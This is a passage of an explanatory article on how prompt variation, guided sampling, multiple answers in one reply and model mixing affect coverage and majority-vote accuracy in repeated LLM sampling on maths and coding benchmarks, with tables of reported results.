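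In the study's opening example, a failure of execution can easily look like a bad approach. The problem asks for the largest value of (x − y)/(x⁴ + y⁴ + 6). Of 1,000 plain samples, 892 used the AM–GM inequality (the average of nonnegative numbers is never less than their geometric mean), which consistently led to a wrong answer. With GuidedSampling, only 77 samples used it. Handa and colleagues present this as relying too much on one theorem.

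But AM–GM does solve the problem. Applied to the four numbers x⁴, 1, 1 and 1, it gives x⁴ + 3 ≥ 4|x|. In the same way, y⁴ + 3 ≥ 4|y|. Adding the two gives

x⁴ + y⁴ + 6 ≥ 4|x| + 4|y| ≥ 4(x − y)

so the fraction is never more than 1/4, a value it reaches at x = 1 and y = −1. The 892 samples had a theorem that works and failed to apply it in the right way. Moving most of them to other theorems may still have been a good idea for this model, but the example doesn't show that the favourite approach was a dead end.

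Qwen2.5-3B's results on HumanEval are clearer evidence that ideas matter. GuidedSampling did worse than plain resampling when Qwen generated its own concepts. It produced an average of only 1.13 distinct concepts per problem, so nearly all its samples for a given problem got the same hint. When Handa and colleagues gave it concepts from Llama-3.2-3B, which produced 7.58 per problem, coverage rose to 83.5%, 3.65 points above plain resampling, which suggests that Qwen could use ideas it hadn't generated itself.

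Later concepts were slightly less useful than early ones. Across all models and benchmarks, samples succeeded 19.8% of the time with the first concept and 16.2% with the fifth. Spreading samples out usually lowers their success rate, and here the drop was small.

### Roles, instructions and nonsense

Any change to the prompt might lead a model to write solutions that differ from its usual ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, using about 400 basic Python exercises. GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 programs for each exercise, with different additions to the prompt.

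| Addition to the prompt | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| None | 82.1% |
| Lines from the nonsense poem *Jabberwocky* | 81.6% |
| A role, such as "perfectionist" or "mentor" | 82.6% |
| An instruction on how to approach the work | 89.9% |

Adding nonsense to the prompt didn't help, and adding roles led to only about two more solved exercises. Adding instructions led to about 31 more, so the content of the added text matters. However, the instructions contain problem-solving advice, which may have improved every sample as well as making the samples more varied. Using the single best instruction for all 100 samples would help separate the two effects.

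A second experiment varied how closely the added text related to the problem. The five kinds of text were baking tips, general advice on learning or problem-solving, ideas for solving the problem, a rephrased version of the question, and an exact copy of it. The solution ideas gave the highest coverage with 40 samples. The baking tips and the exact copy gave no improvement.

Wang, Chen and colleagues explain this pattern with a theorem about two properties of the prompts. The prompts should have different failure rates on the same problem, which is also why mixed plans did better in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. Each prompt should also be nearly as good as the original when used alone. Exact copies have identical failure rates, and a prompt with baking tips does noticeably worse than the original.

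They then gave GPT-4o-mini ideas from different sources, with 100 samples per problem. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

| Source of the ideas | MMLU-Pro (200 questions) | MATH (100 problems) | HumanEval (164 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ideas | 78.5% | 73.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini itself | 83.5% | 76.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model | 80.0% | 74.0% | 92.1% |
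| Four models, including GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 79.0% | 95.1% |

All the differences favour the added ideas, but many are tiny. With its own ideas added, the model solved three more MATH problems and four more HumanEval problems. MATH answers had to match the answer key exactly, so part of the MATH gain could come from writing the same answer in more ways.

These experiments meet more of the conditions for a fair comparison than most. Wang, Chen and colleagues counted the tokens used to generate ideas, and prompts with ideas still solved more HumanEval problems for the same number of tokens. Asking for 10 or 50 ideas at once worked better than asking for one at a time. The researchers also tried temperatures from 0 to 1.4. The best result with varied instructions beat the best plain result by 2.6%, so a poorly chosen temperature doesn't explain the whole gain.

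The gains also remained when the model reasoned before writing its program. In that setting, varied prompts raised coverage by up to 4.7% on HumanEval with GPT-4o-mini. They raised it by up to 7.4% on a harder set of programming problems with Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model.

Stronger models don't always benefit, though. On HumanEval, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 90.9% to 95.7% with its own ideas, while the 72-billion-parameter version stayed at 96.3%. The larger model had only six problems left to solve, so this result is weak evidence of how it would do on a harder test.

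Some gains came from prompts that contained no solution ideas. With ten samples per problem on HumanEval, the best rephrasing method raised coverage by 6.5% to 13.7%, depending on the model. Translating the question into Chinese and back raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage by 5.7%. Rephrasing may correct a misreading of the question, so higher coverage from varied prompts doesn't prove that the model found new approaches. Researchers have also had models reason in different languages, but that evidence comes from open-ended tasks, which have no single right answer.

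### Variety can spoil a vote

A majority vote may become less accurate as samples become more varied. Suppose 40% of plain samples give the right answer and 35% give the most common wrong one. A vote over enough samples will pick the right answer. If varied prompts change these shares to 30% and 32%, the vote will pick the wrong one, although a hundred samples almost certainly include the right answer in both cases. When Wang, Chen and colleagues used majority votes on MATH, varied prompts did not consistently improve on plain resampling.

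Handa and colleagues report that, with majority voting, GuidedSampling averaged 35.9% accuracy over eight combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 32.8% for plain resampling. But the entire advantage comes from one combination, Llama on HumanEval, where accuracy rose by 25 points. The average change over the other seven was close to zero because large gains and losses cancelled out.

Lee and colleagues found clearer gains. For Llama, a vote among 16 solutions was right 57.4% of the time when the solutions used four approaches and 45.0% when they used one. However, that one approach was again chosen at random. If it regularly leads to the same mistake, the wrong answer wins the vote unless solutions from other approaches outvote it. Varying the approach helps less if the model already prefers a reliable one under plain resampling.

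### Several answers in one reply

A simpler way to avoid repetition is to let the model see its earlier answers. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on grade-school mathematics questions from GSM8K. Plain resampling drew five samples. In enumeration, the model wrote several solutions in one reply. In iteration, it wrote five solutions one at a time, with the earlier ones in the prompt.

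The table shows how often at least one solution in the set was correct.

| Model | Plain resampling | Enumeration | Iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95% | 91% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 94% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 94% | 79% | 92% |

Plain resampling solved the most questions with all five models, although the other two methods produced more varied solutions. Troshin and colleagues measured variety partly by the share of distinct arithmetic steps in a set of solutions. With Qwen3-8B, switching from plain resampling to iteration raised this share from 35% to 80% but lowered the share of questions solved by one percentage point.

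Enumeration was at a disadvantage because the prompt didn't specify how many solutions to return. The models returned an average of 2.3 to 3.9 usable solutions, compared with more than four for plain resampling. Enumeration also needed only one call, so the two methods didn't use the same amount of computation. Iteration usually returned about five solutions but still did worse than plain resampling. With Qwen3-14B, the average solution was correct 73% of the time under iteration and 94% under plain resampling, a loss too large for variety to make up.

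The measure of variety may also count errors as new steps. In an example from the study, two solutions contain the step 0.6 × 600 = 360, and a third contains (3/5) × 600 = 280. The third solution's step counts as new, although it is the same calculation with an arithmetic error.

Variety has little room to help on GSM8K, because these models already answer most of the questions correctly and few questions have several distinct approaches. The result is still a useful warning that more varied attempts may not produce more correct answers. It agrees with the coding experiment in which Gemma produced far more varied algorithms on request but solved hardly any more problems.

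### When is a second model better than more samples?

On any single problem, the best plan is to draw every sample from the model with the higher success rate on that problem. Mixing models helps only because the better model can change from problem to problem and isn't known in advance.

Suppose a benchmark has two equal halves. Model X solves problems in the first half 30% of the time and those in the second half 1% of the time. Model Y has a success rate of 10% on both halves. Model Z has a success rate of 10% on the first half and 0.5% on the second. The table shows coverage with 20 samples per problem.

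| Samples | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from X | 99.9% | 18.2% | 59.1% |
| 10 from X and 10 from Y | 99.0% | 68.5% | 83.7% |
| 10 from X and 10 from Z | 99.0% | 14.0% | 56.5% |

Y is weaker than X on average, but combining the two works very well because Y is ten times as likely as X to solve the problems that are hard for X. Z is worse than X on every problem, so replacing X's last ten samples with samples from Z lowers the chance of solving a problem. The loss is small, because those ten samples from X weren't adding much.

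In Epoch AI's FrontierMath runs, GPT-5 gained little from its last 16 runs, while ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other run had solved. Replacing half of GPT-5's 32 runs with ChatGPT Agent runs would therefore have brought coverage to about 50% or more, although ChatGPT Agent's web search may explain more of the gain than the use of a second model.

Without such a difference in tools, the gains can be much smaller. *Query and Conquer* (2025) tested mixtures of models on writing SQL database queries. Mixing models typically raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point with the same total number of samples. Pairing Qwen Coder 32B with the weaker Llama 70B did slightly better than using Qwen alone, and adding the more capable Gemini helped further. These figures are for the final selected answer, so the gain in coverage may have been larger or smaller.

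By contrast, an ensemble of two AlphaCode models of different sizes did slightly worse than the larger model alone. Both models learned from the same data, so the smaller one probably had few strengths that the larger one lacked.

Models from different companies had shared favourites in Hou and Tang's logic puzzles, which suggests that their strengths don't always differ. The four frontier models that Yang and colleagues tested listed more human strategies together than any one did alone, but together they used four requests per problem instead of one.

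A second model can also supply ideas for the first model to turn into solutions. A weak partner is less wasteful in this role because it doesn't have to carry out its own suggestions. Llama's concepts helped Qwen2.5-3B this way on HumanEval. In experiments by Wang, Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini did better with its own ideas than with GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but it did best with ideas pooled from both models and two small open ones. Compared with its own ideas alone, the pool helped it solve seven more MMLU-Pro questions out of 200, three more MATH problems out of 100 and three more HumanEval problems out of 164.
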